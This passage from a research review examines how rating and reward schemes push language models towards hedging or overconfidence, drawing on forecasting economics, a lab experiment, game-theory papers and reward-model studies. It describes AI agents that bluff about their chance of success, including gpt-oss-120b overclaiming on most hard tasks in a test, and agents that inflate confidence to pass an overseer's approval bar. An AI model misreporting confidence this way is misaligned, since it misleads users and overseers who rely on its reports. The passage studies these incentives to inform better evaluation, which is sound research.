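The following table compares the four cases, again with standard deviations of one percentage point. The last column gives the squared difference between the forecast and actual growth, averaged over all possible signals. Announcing 2% every time would give a value of 1.

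| Situation | Forecast when the signal is 4% | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 3% | 0.50 |
| Reputation, evaluator expects honesty | 2.5% | 0.63 |
| Reputation, evaluator anticipates strategy | "Above 2%", meaning 2.56% | 0.68 |
| Winner-take-all contest | 3.24% | 0.53 |

In this example, the shrewd evaluator gets the two-message forecast, which is less accurate than the shaded one. A reader who knows the formula can recover the exact signal from a shaded forecast or an exaggerated contest forecast, but not from a two-message forecast such as "above 2%".

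Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the honest 3% is the forecaster's best report if the evaluator commits in advance to rate forecasters by the size of their error, without trying to infer the signal behind the forecast. This commitment resembles a proper scoring rule, since her reward depends only on her forecast and the outcome. Honesty fails in the reputation model because the evaluator uses everything he knows after the event to judge her.

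Real forecasters may face pressure from both reputation and contests at once. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two in one model and find that forecasts are too cautious when reputation matters more, exaggerated when the contest matters more, and truthful only if the two pressures balance exactly.

### Forecasters who know their own ability

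All these models of caution assume that forecasters don't know how good they are. A forecaster who knows her signals are precise should move further from the public expectation than a weak colleague would, so a bold forecast can be evidence of ability. This gives weak forecasters a reason to be bold too. Economists use the term anti-herding for exaggerating how much one's forecast differs from the public expectation.

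Prendergast and Stole (1996) model managers who know their own ability and are judged by a market that never observes the truth. Early in their careers, these managers overreact to their private information to look able. Later they become reluctant to change course, because doing so would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. In the last row of the worked example, the evaluator also never learns the truth, but the forecaster moves towards the expected answer. She does not know her own ability, so she can only say what a good forecaster would most probably say.

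In the examples in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk*, however, a forecaster who knows her own ability exaggerates if the evaluator expects her to state her beliefs honestly. If he expects her to report her raw evidence instead, she remains cautious, though less so the abler she is. In these models, herding therefore depends on whether forecasters know their own ability, whether the evaluator learns the truth, and how he interprets their reports.

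### Evidence from analysts' careers

Security analysts at brokerages forecast companies' earnings, and their careers leave a long public record. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At equal accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus. As the theory of caution would predict, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, issued fewer early forecasts and revised their forecasts more often.

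This is good evidence that boldness was risky for newcomers, but it does not establish an asymmetric penalty. A brokerage that punished every bold forecast, right or wrong, could produce the same pattern as one that punished bold errors more than it rewarded bold successes. Dismissals also show only punishments, not rewards. Testing for asymmetry would require data on how much a correct bold forecast improved an analyst's prospects and how much an incorrect one harmed them.

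Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* also examined promotions. Relatively accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage, but so were analysts more optimistic than the consensus, even at equal accuracy. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their own brokerage had helped to sell. These employers seem to have wanted something other than good information, a motive that the reputation models leave out. Their analysts had a reason to depart from the consensus, but only by being more optimistic.

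Caution among newer analysts may reflect weaker information as well as fear of dismissal. Clement and Tse (2005) classified analysts' forecasts as bold or herding and found the bold ones more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage. Researchers cannot easily separate the two explanations in a field study because they cannot see an analyst's private evidence.

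### A laboratory test

In an experiment, researchers can control that evidence. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, recreated the two-answer model with 94 participants. Each round used a ball whose coloured core stood for the truth and whose coloured shell stood for the evidence. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the uninformative urn, the shell was blue or orange with equal probability, whatever the core.

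A participant acting as reporter reported the shell's color. Reporters had to report a blue shell truthfully but could describe an orange shell as blue. A participant acting as evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was more accurate. The core was blue 60% of the time in some rounds and 80% in others.

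As in the worked example, the evidence in this game is right 75% of the time on average, and the limit for honest reporting is a public belief of 75%. Reporters with some practice chose the honest plan 49% of the time when the probability of blue was 60%, and 37% of the time when it was 80%. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters misreported much more at 60% than the theory requires.

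About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time under both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest under both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched from honesty to misreporting, as would be optimal under the theory.

The evaluators' estimates directly measure how people reward success and punish error, which the career studies do not. The table shows the average estimates, in per cent. An evaluator who learned nothing from a round should have answered 50.

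| Report | Blue has a 60% chance | Blue has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected colour (blue), right | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Expected colour (blue), wrong | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| Surprising colour (orange), right | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Surprising colour (orange), wrong | 15.2 | 16.8 |

A surprising report gained the reporter about 9 points if it proved right and lost her 33 to 35, about four times as much, if it proved wrong. For the expected colour, the loss was about three times the gain. Evaluators had good reason to react more strongly to errors. A report of orange, the surprising colour, could not be a lie, so a wrong one proved that the ball came from the uninformative urn. A perfect calculation would have set the estimate at 0 after a wrong orange report and raised it to 66.7 after a right one, for a ratio of 3. The evaluators therefore penalised surprising errors too little, but they under-rewarded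 surprising successes by an even larger proportion.

This is an asymmetric penalty from human evaluators who were paid to be accurate and had no stake in caution. Even so, misreporting was not always the better strategy. Given how the evaluators behaved, it raised a reporter's expected estimate by about 10 points when blue had an 80% chance, but honesty was better by about 2 points when blue had a 60% chance. About half of the reporters' choices at 60% were dishonest even though they gained nothing by it.

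To find out why, the experimenters replaced the human evaluators with computers. One version was programmed to treat reporters as honest in every round. The 47 people who faced it chose honesty about 66% of the time at a 60% chance of blue, 17 percentage points more often than those who faced human evaluators. At 80%, where misreporting was still advantageous, they behaved like the group with human evaluators. A second version started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and updated its estimate after each round. The 48 people who faced it behaved like the group with human evaluators at both 60% and 80%.

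A predictable evaluator can therefore help people find the best strategy, which may be honesty or misreporting, depending on how strong the public expectation is. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari concludes from the experiment that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate they proved to be, not by the advice itself.

### Do economic forecasters herd?

Studies of forecasters who predict quantities such as growth, inflation and exchange rates disagree even about whether these forecasters herd or do the opposite. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, lists 20 earlier studies. Ten found anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, seven found some form of herding, two found both and one found neither. The studies used different definitions and methods, so counting them cannot resolve the disagreement.

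Clements shows that common tests can find both herding and anti-herding in the same forecasts when neither is present. Suppose a random error makes an economist's inflation forecast too high this quarter. Next quarter the error is gone and her forecast falls back towards the average forecast, which counts as herding under one test. Another test compares her original forecast with the outcome. Because of the error, inflation tends to come out nearer the average forecast than she predicted, which counts as anti-herding, or exaggerating her differences from others.

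He then applied such tests to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using about 150 individuals for each forecasting horizon. The first test indicated herding in about 60% of the inflation forecasters, and the second indicated anti-herding in about half of them. A third test, which is robust to random errors, seldom indicated either. Clements concluded that the forecasters differed mainly because of individual noise or imperfect information, and that the evidence for strategic behaviour was far from compelling.

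The choice of survey limits what one can conclude about reputation, because the survey keeps individual forecasts anonymous so that economists will say what they really believe. Finding no herding there does not rule out herding among forecasters whose names appear beside their numbers. But Ottaviani and Sørensen themselves cite studies of financial analysts whose errors fit the contest theory better than the reputation theory, because their high forecasts tended to be too high. The evidence that reputation makes forecasters cautious is stronger in laboratory experiments and among early-career analysts than among forecasters in general.

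### How far a reward model resembles these evaluators

The reward model typically stays frozen during a round of RLHF, so it resembles the naive evaluator in the forecasting model. That evaluator keeps treating 2.5% as the honest report of a 3% signal even after every forecaster with a 4% signal has learned to say 2.5%. Within a round, the theory would therefore predict answers shaded towards what the evaluator expects, rather than the coarse two-message reports that a suspicious evaluator would get. A developer who measured this shading could correct for it fairly easily.

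Between rounds, developers may collect new ratings from people who are used to the assistant's style and discount its hedges. The evaluator then begins to learn, as the second computer version did in the experiment. If raters start treating every "probably" as meaningless, a model can no longer use the word to express real doubt, and the damage is harder to undo.

A frozen reward model is not necessarily naive, however, because it preserves whatever its raters believed, including any suspicion of confident answers. A fixed evaluator also does not necessarily cause distortion. For example, forecasters are honest with an evaluator who commits to scoring them by the size of their error. An automatic grader with a reliable answer key comes close to that case if it also scores stated confidence.

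The analogy with language models is weaker here because most of the economic models let the evaluator see the outcome before judging, and a reward model does not see it. Where a reward model has not learned the facts, it is closer to the evaluator who never learns the truth, and the forecaster does best by giving that evaluator the expected answer even when he believes another. If most raters assumed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a language model might do best by saying "Sydney" even if it knew the answer was Canberra. Experiments on language models are needed to test whether they drift towards consensus answers in this way.

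Ordinary training also involves no reputation. A reward model scores each answer separately and keeps no estimate of the assistant's ability from one question to the next. The formula L = a/(1 − a) describes an evaluator who is trying to find out how able someone is, so it gives no reason to expect the same penalty from a reward model. Hörner and Onuchic avoid this difficulty by modelling an AI system that seeks approval directly.

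A forecaster has to work out what will impress her audience. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this reasoning, so it may find the best-rewarded strategy more reliably than the participants in the experiment, many of whom misreported when honesty was the better strategy or told the truth when misreporting was. But training responds only to differences between answers the model produces, so it cannot reinforce shaded answers if the model never tries one.

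The economic models give clear reasons for an adviser to repeat the expected answer or to state a direction without a magnitude, but they give less support to the idea that language models would learn to overuse "I don't know". Most of them do not include that answer as an option. Backus and Little's model does, and in it concern for reputation makes experts bluff when they should abstain. A language model would have a reason to overuse abstention only if its reward model rewarded abstention more than Backus and Little's evaluator does.

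## Game-theory models of AI systems that seek approval

Training or deployment can reward a language model for beating another answer, for being used, or for getting permission to act. Three papers from 2026 each model a game with one of these rewards. Overconfidence is the usual distortion in two of them, and excessive caution appears only under particular conditions.

### Being chosen over a rival answer

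*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who compares answers from two chatbots. One chatbot has the source or tool needed to answer the question. The other has neither but can still invent a plausible answer. The judge must pick one chatbot without knowing which is informed. She earns 1 if she picks the informed chatbot and 0 otherwise, and each chatbot earns 1 if she picks it.

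The right answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the judge's own estimate is always within 0.5 of the truth, with every error in that range equally likely. She can then rule out any answer more than 0.5 from her estimate. If the informed chatbot tells the truth, its answer always passes this test, so she knows to pick it whenever the other chatbot's answer fails. When both answers pass, she cannot tell the chatbots apart if the uninformed one also makes up answers with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely.

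Suppose the evaluator breaks ties by tossing a coin. An answer of 0 then passes 50% of the time and an answer of 1 only 25%, because few of her estimates fall near the ends of the range. The uninformed chatbot therefore does best by always saying 0. This is the bias towards the evaluator's expectations that Ottaviani and Sørensen found in forecasters. An evaluator who noticed the pattern would start to treat 0 as a sign of ignorance, but one who judged by a fixed rule would keep rewarding it.

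The judge can remove the incentive by breaking ties in favour of the more extreme answer, meaning the one farther from the middle of the range and so less likely to look plausible in advance. The table shows how well the uninformed chatbot does under each tie-breaking rule.

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Looks plausible | Chosen overall, coin toss | Wins a tie, extremes favoured | Chosen overall, extremes favoured |
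|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

When the judge favours extreme answers, every invented answer has the same 21% chance of being chosen. The uninformed chatbot therefore gains nothing from playing safe and is willing to spread its answers evenly. The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, because the truth always passes the plausibility test and a false answer can only reduce its chance of being chosen. The judge picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she could not do better in any other equilibrium, in a more elaborate debate, or by committing to a selection rule in advance. Favouring extremes does not reduce her chance of picking the informed chatbot, since she does it only when the two answers are equally credible.

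This differs from the forecasting models because the judge makes a choice. If each chatbot's reward were the judge's belief that it was informed, two equally credible answers would have to earn the same reward. Equal rewards would have the same effect as a coin toss, and safe answers would again have the advantage.

The game also has worse equilibria, including one in which neither chatbot's answer is informative and the judge picks at random. The result therefore shows that comparing answers can support truthfulness, but not that training would produce it.

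### When the uninformed chatbot plays safe

Even with the best tie-breaking, an uninformed chatbot gives safer answers if the judge already trusts it more than its rival. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the informed one, its answers stay within 0.67 of the middle, which is the 40% chance she gives its rival divided by the 60% she gives it. If she thinks the chance is 80%, they stay within 0.25. An uninformed chatbot that she trusts less than its rival still uses the whole range. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by changing what evaluators know about a system's identity and seeing whether its errors move towards answers the evaluators already expected.

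The drift also depends on how the right answers are distributed and on the pattern of the judge's errors. If right answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, the uninformed chatbot stops giving answers beyond a certain distance from it. If the judge's errors follow a smooth curve with no sharp limit, she can no longer rule out any answer completely. The chatbot then gives every possible answer some of the time, but gives the middle ones more often than they are right.

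Competition also affects how chatbots answer. When a judge compares a single chatbot with a fixed alternative, an uninformed chatbot can give extreme answers too often, because an extreme answer that fits what the judge knows is stronger evidence of expertise than a moderate one.

These safe answers resemble herding more than hedging, because the uninformed chatbot gives a definite number without expressing doubt and has no information to conceal. An "I don't know" would make it clearer to readers whether the chatbot was guessing, but the game does not allow that reply.

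### Being paid for every task the user hands over

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. For example, the user might be an engineer who could write the code herself. In the paper's main numerical case, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort reduces her payoff by 0.5. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.1 even if the agent fails. She therefore gains from delegating only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

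The agent privately learns whether a task is easy, in which case it has an 85% chance of success, or hard, in which case it has a 15% chance. It then reports one of these two figures to the user. Honest agents always report the true figure, while strategic agents report whichever figure earns them the most in fees over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, which is how often their tasks turn out to be easy. The user doesn't know an agent's honesty or ability and revises her opinion of both after each round. If she doesn't delegate the task, she never sees whether the agent would have succeeded.

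Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

How often the agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it. If its reputation is strong enough to survive one, it claims high confidence on every task. If one failure would end the user's trust, a bluff on a hard task earns this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. With a weight of δ on the current round and 1 − δ on the next, bluffing every time pays when

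δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or δ > 0.46

A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then treat failures as bad luck again, and bluffing would carry no penalty.

The agent could also under-report, claiming 15% on an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Honest agents always give easy tasks a high report, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting requires a user who thinks honest agents are a minority. If she thinks 40% of agents are honest, strategic agents must call every easy task hard and at least two-thirds of hard tasks easy. These agents misreport in both directions, which differs from general caution.

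### A language model in the agent's place

To see how a real model would play, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt stated the rules, the user's current beliefs, the weight on each round and the exact chance of success, so a false report could not come from poor self-knowledge. The researchers collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of beliefs and weights.

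The model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. It still bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks. The payoffs it wrote down before choosing suggest that it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high report. They implied an average chance of 68% in cases where the user was certain to accept. The model also behaved as if one failure could ruin its reputation when its reputation was secure.

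Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who takes such reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent misreports could recover only the other 29%. These figures assume that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which the experiment did not test.

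In another experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of being right on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game. The table covers 1,088 pairs of responses to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Right answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
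| Right answers when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Extra confidence in right answers over wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

The model was already overconfident when asked plainly, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Part of that increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The last row matters most to a user choosing which answers to trust, because the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well in the game.

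The experiment is weaker evidence about training, because the prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such agents need not report truthfully, and that it should maximize its pay. The result shows that a model will overclaim when given a reason to, but not that RLHF would give it one. The wording of the prompt also mattered a good deal. Across five versions, the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56%, the headline figure, to 86%.

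### Being scored for accuracy and rewarded for approval

A developer might try to stop such inflation by scoring stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows why this fails if a high report also brings a separate benefit. In its game, an AI agent observes the probability p that its proposed action will succeed and reports a probability r. An overseer uses the report to decide whether the agent may act without human review. The agent's payoff depends on both its accuracy score and whether it is approved. The overseer wants to approve only actions whose true probability of success exceeds a break-even level.

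Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of p adds (r − p)² to the agent's expected penalty. Suppose the break-even probability is 0.6 and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in the same units. If the overseer approves every report of 0.6 or more, an agent with a 45% chance of success can report 0.6, which adds 0.0225 to its expected penalty but gains it 0.04 from approval. Every agent with a chance of success above 40% therefore wins approval.

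The overseer can correct for this by raising the bar until an agent at exactly 0.6 has nothing to gain by reaching it:

(r − 0.6)² = 0.04, so r = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve, after the reserve price in an auction. The table shows how agents respond to it.

| True chance of success | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | No |
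| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | Yes |

Every decision is now correct, but many reports are false. All agents whose true chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.8 report 0.8. If true chances are evenly spread, actions with that report succeed only 70% of the time. This doesn't harm an overseer who needs only a yes or no, but it would mislead a clinician who reads the number as a measure of a patient's risk.

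The right bar depends on the scoring rule. The log score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. In this example, it penalizes a lie of a given size more than twice as heavily as the Brier score does, so the bar falls from 0.8 to about 0.73.

### Why screening and honest reports conflict

The overseer could use a gentler rule, under which the chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 for a report of 0 to 1 for a report of 1. Under the Brier score, nearly every agent would then inflate its report by 0.02, which the overseer could subtract. But she would also approve an agent with a 30% chance of success about a third of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule is best for the overseer. Any rule that sorts agents correctly makes those between the break-even point and the reserve inflate their reports.

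The rule does not need a sudden cut-off, however. In the example, the overseer could approve reports between 0.6 and 0.8 with probability (r − 0.6)²/0.04, so that a report of 0.7 has a 25% chance. Agents would respond exactly as they do to a cut-off at 0.8, except that an agent at exactly 0.6 would be indifferent between several reports. If the probability rose more slowly, some worthwhile agents would choose reports that were not certain to be approved.

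Reducing the value of approval relative to accuracy shrinks the inflation. If training gave accuracy four times as much weight, approval would be worth 0.01 in units of score and the bar would fall to 0.7. If approval were worth more than 0.16, even claiming certainty would lower the score too little to deter every agent below 0.6. The overseer could respond by approving only some of the agents that claimed certainty. With approval worth 0.32, approving half of them would keep out every agent below 0.6, but it would also turn away half of the agents above 0.6.

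Charging an agent as much for approval as the approval is worth to it would remove its reason to lie. Lovén and Tarkoma doubt that an overseer could collect this charge from an AI agent that has no budget and whose rewards were fixed in training.

### Which rewards produce caution

The predictions differ mainly because high confidence earns different things in each game.

| Game | What earns a reward | Usual distortion | When caution appears |
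|---|---|---|---|
| Hörner and Onuchic | Being chosen over a rival | None from the informed chatbot | An uninformed chatbot gives safe answers if, for example, ties are random or the judge already trusts it |
| Arghal and colleagues | A fee for each delegated task, right or wrong | Overclaiming | Under-reporting of easy tasks, only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority |
| Lovén and Tarkoma | Accuracy, plus approval for high reports | Overclaiming up to the bar | Not while a higher report can only help approval |

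In Lovén and Tarkoma's formula, an extra reward can distort stated confidence upward or downward. Under the Brier score, a small extra reward shifts the report by about half the slope of that reward. A bonus for modesty that fell steadily from 0.04 at zero stated confidence to nothing at full confidence would lower almost every report by 0.02. The InstructGPT project's instruction to reward "epistemic humility" may have worked as such a bonus.

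An extra penalty for confident errors can have a larger effect. Suppose a grader uses the Brier score but adds a penalty of 0.1 for any wrong answer with a stated confidence of 80% or more. A model that is 85% sure and reports 85% faces an expected extra penalty of 0.015. Reporting just under 80% avoids this and worsens its expected Brier score by only about 0.0025. Every model between 80% and 90% sure would do the same, so their reports would pile up just below 80%. The asymmetric penalty therefore produces the reverse of the pile-up at 0.8 in the approval game.

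The Confidence Game can also produce caution if the user never adapts. Suppose the user stops delegating after a single failure but keeps her trust in an agent that gives a low report, and the agent puts 5% of its weight on the current round. Compared with a low report, a high report gains the agent 0.05 of a fee if it succeeds and loses it 0.90 if it fails. The error penalty L is therefore 18, and the agent needs a 95% chance of success before a high report is worthwhile, so it would call a task hard even if it had an 85% chance of succeeding.

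This does not last if the user responds to the agent's behaviour. In one equilibrium for an agent this patient, the user forgives about 94% of failures, which makes a high report on an easy task worthwhile again. Arghal and colleagues prove a limit on under-reporting, but it applies only to such equilibria. In their experiment, the language model gave low reports on 33 easy tasks, and seven of those reports were its best choice given how the user would react. A frozen reward model is closer to a user who never adapts, so a severe penalty could make a model cautious without the evaluator correcting it.

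### How well the games fit RLHF

Human raters in RLHF choose between answers, as Hörner and Onuchic assume. But the answers usually come from the same model, as in the InstructGPT project, so neither necessarily comes from a better-informed source. The game better fits a side-by-side test of two different systems. Its conclusion about truthfulness also holds when both systems have imperfect information, provided the weaker system's information is a noisier version of the stronger one's. The proof does not cover two systems with independent sources of information.

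The tie-breaking rule is harder to carry over. The judge is indifferent in a tie, so she has no reason of her own to favour the extreme answer by exactly the amount that keeps the chatbots in equilibrium. A reward model also scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect a tie.

A reward model could score each plausible answer by its chance of winning a tie when extremes are favoured, and give implausible answers 0. Under this rule, a chatbot that knew the right answer was 0.8 would score 0.61 on average by telling the truth and 0.67 by saying 1. A preference for extreme answers that supports honesty when answers are compared could therefore cause exaggeration when each answer is scored on its own.

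The Confidence Game is further from ordinary RLHF. Its agent earns the same fee for failure as for success, whereas a rater who spots an error will usually mark the answer down. Ordinary RLHF also lacks the concern for reputation that restrains the agent. The game describes a product that earns more the more people use it. Arghal and colleagues argue that nobody has to design such a goal, because tuning on human feedback can also produce manipulative behaviour.

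Lovén and Tarkoma's agent states a numerical probability and is scored once the outcome is known. Ordinary RLHF involves neither step. The closest real case is a model that is trained with a Brier-score reward and also gains from being allowed to act. If a cut-off were applied only after training and had no effect on later rewards, the model would have no incentive to inflate its stated probability.

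The overseer must also know how much the agent values approval, and Lovén and Tarkoma list this requirement among the obstacles to using their result. If she sets the bar at 0.8 for an approval value of 0.04 but the true value is 0.09, agents with only a 50% chance will pass. Checking outcomes would eventually expose the inflation, but inflation half as large takes about four times as many outcomes to detect.

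All three games restrict the AI system to definite reports, so they cannot predict when a model would give a vague answer, such as saying only that Australia's capital is a city in the south-east when it knows which city. A low report in the Confidence Game does work much like an abstention, because the user usually does the task herself and then never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded.

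## How raters, users and reward models treat confident and hedged answers

The hypothesis assumes that evaluators penalize a confident error more than they reward a confident correct answer. Few studies measure both the penalty and the reward. Most compare a plain answer with a hedged version of the same answer and record which one the evaluator scores higher. These comparisons still test the hypothesis, because hedging can protect a model only if a hedged error scores higher than a plain one.

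### Evaluators with instructions to favour caution

InstructGPT is the most direct evidence for the premise, but its developers only suspected that telling contractors to reward "epistemic humility" had made it hedge. To test this, they would have had to train one model on ratings collected with that instruction and another on ratings collected without it.

A written rubric can also rank confident errors last. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one for an automatic grader to score honesty from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, while "I don't know" gets 3.

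Whether this penalty is asymmetric depends on the marks for right answers. If a confident right answer gets 5, that is 2 points more than "I don't know", and a confident error gets 2 points less. The gain and loss are equal, so the error penalty L is 1, and a model that is 60% sure should answer. If a hedged right answer gets 4, the marks match the "half stakes" scores described earlier, which give a model no reason to hedge. An evaluator can therefore give confident errors the lowest mark without rewarding excessive caution.

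### Hedges in human preference data

Annotators without such instructions seem to slightly prefer texts without hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges and for expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used these datasets to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

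Annotators favoured plain statements over both hedges and expressions of certainty. Like hedges, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

These comparisons do not hold the answer fixed, so annotators may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse. In *Wrong with Confidence*, for example, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers but only 11.1% of their right ones. Suppose a rater cannot check an answer and thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong. At those rates, she should raise her estimate of the chance of error to 69% if the answer is hedged and lower it to 46% if it is not. She therefore has a good reason to prefer the unhedged answer even if she doesn't dislike hedging.

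Zhou and colleagues then tested the OpenAssistant reward model. They had it score only the opening words of replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the formula that links reward scores to preferences, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The annotators' actual preference was much weaker. But reward models don't usually score openings without answers, so the test may overstate how heavily this one penalizes hedges in complete replies.

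The same study compared three versions of GPT-3. The original model and a version trained on human examples both produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. This is consistent with a reward model that penalizes hedges, although the released versions may have differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding more hedged text to preference data and training annotators to recognise their bias. They warned that swapping the labels on existing comparisons might introduce new biases, and they did not test any of these changes.

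### Reward models when only the stated confidence changes

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated confidence from quality by attaching different levels of confidence to the same answer. The experiment used RewardBench, a test of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The researchers added a line stating the assistant's confidence as a random number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

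The table gives results for three evaluators. ArmoRM and the Llama-3 model are ordinary reward models. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained directly on preferences, and its probabilities can serve as reward scores. The last row shows the Llama-3 reward model after a repair.

| Evaluator | High confidence beats low on the better response | High confidence beats low on the worse response | Worse response wins, no confidence stated | Worse response wins when it states high confidence and the better one low |
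|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Llama-3 reward model, repaired | 64% | 38% | 18% | 31% |

An evaluator that punished confident errors would favour low confidence on the worse responses. All three originals favoured high confidence, two of them overwhelmingly. With ArmoRM, a few words about confidence made the worse response win most of the time. A worse response in RewardBench is not always factually wrong, so these figures measure how the evaluators treat confidence in poor answers generally, not only in incorrect ones.

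In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each question had a definite right answer, and the replies expressed confidence through wording rather than a number. Plain replies began "The answer is", while hedged replies began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The researchers argued that a sound reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

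The table shows how often each reward model ordered two of these pairs correctly, averaged over four question sets. The ideal is 100% in every column. The "after" columns show the results of a repair.

| Reward model | Hedged error beats plain error, before | After | Hedged right answer beats plain error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 28% | 60% |
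| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 46% | 72% |

Before the repair, all five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, had one of the strongest biases. Hedging a right answer also reduced its chance of scoring above an unhedged wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

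Under this kind of scoring, the plain form usually does better than the hedged one whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model has no reason to add "I'm not entirely sure", even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. This is the opposite of the "free hedges" case, in which a hedge removed the penalty for an error.

Neither Leng and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer with "I don't know", so a reward model that penalizes hedging could still score "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

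### Repairing the reward models

Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. The first adds training examples that favor high stated confidence for better responses and low stated confidence for worse ones. This reversed the Llama-3 reward model's preference for high confidence in worse responses, though it still chose high confidence for 38% of them (last row of their table). Its ability to tell better from worse responses when no confidence was stated hardly changed.

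The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores what remains, and then calculates

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer alone, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8, and an answer 1 point below it loses 0.8. At 10% confidence, the above-average answer loses 0.8 and the below-average answer gains 0.8.

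The adjustment is therefore symmetric, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Because it is linear in s, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. The adjustment also measures success by the reward model's score, so it rewards confidence in a false answer if the reward model scores that answer highly.

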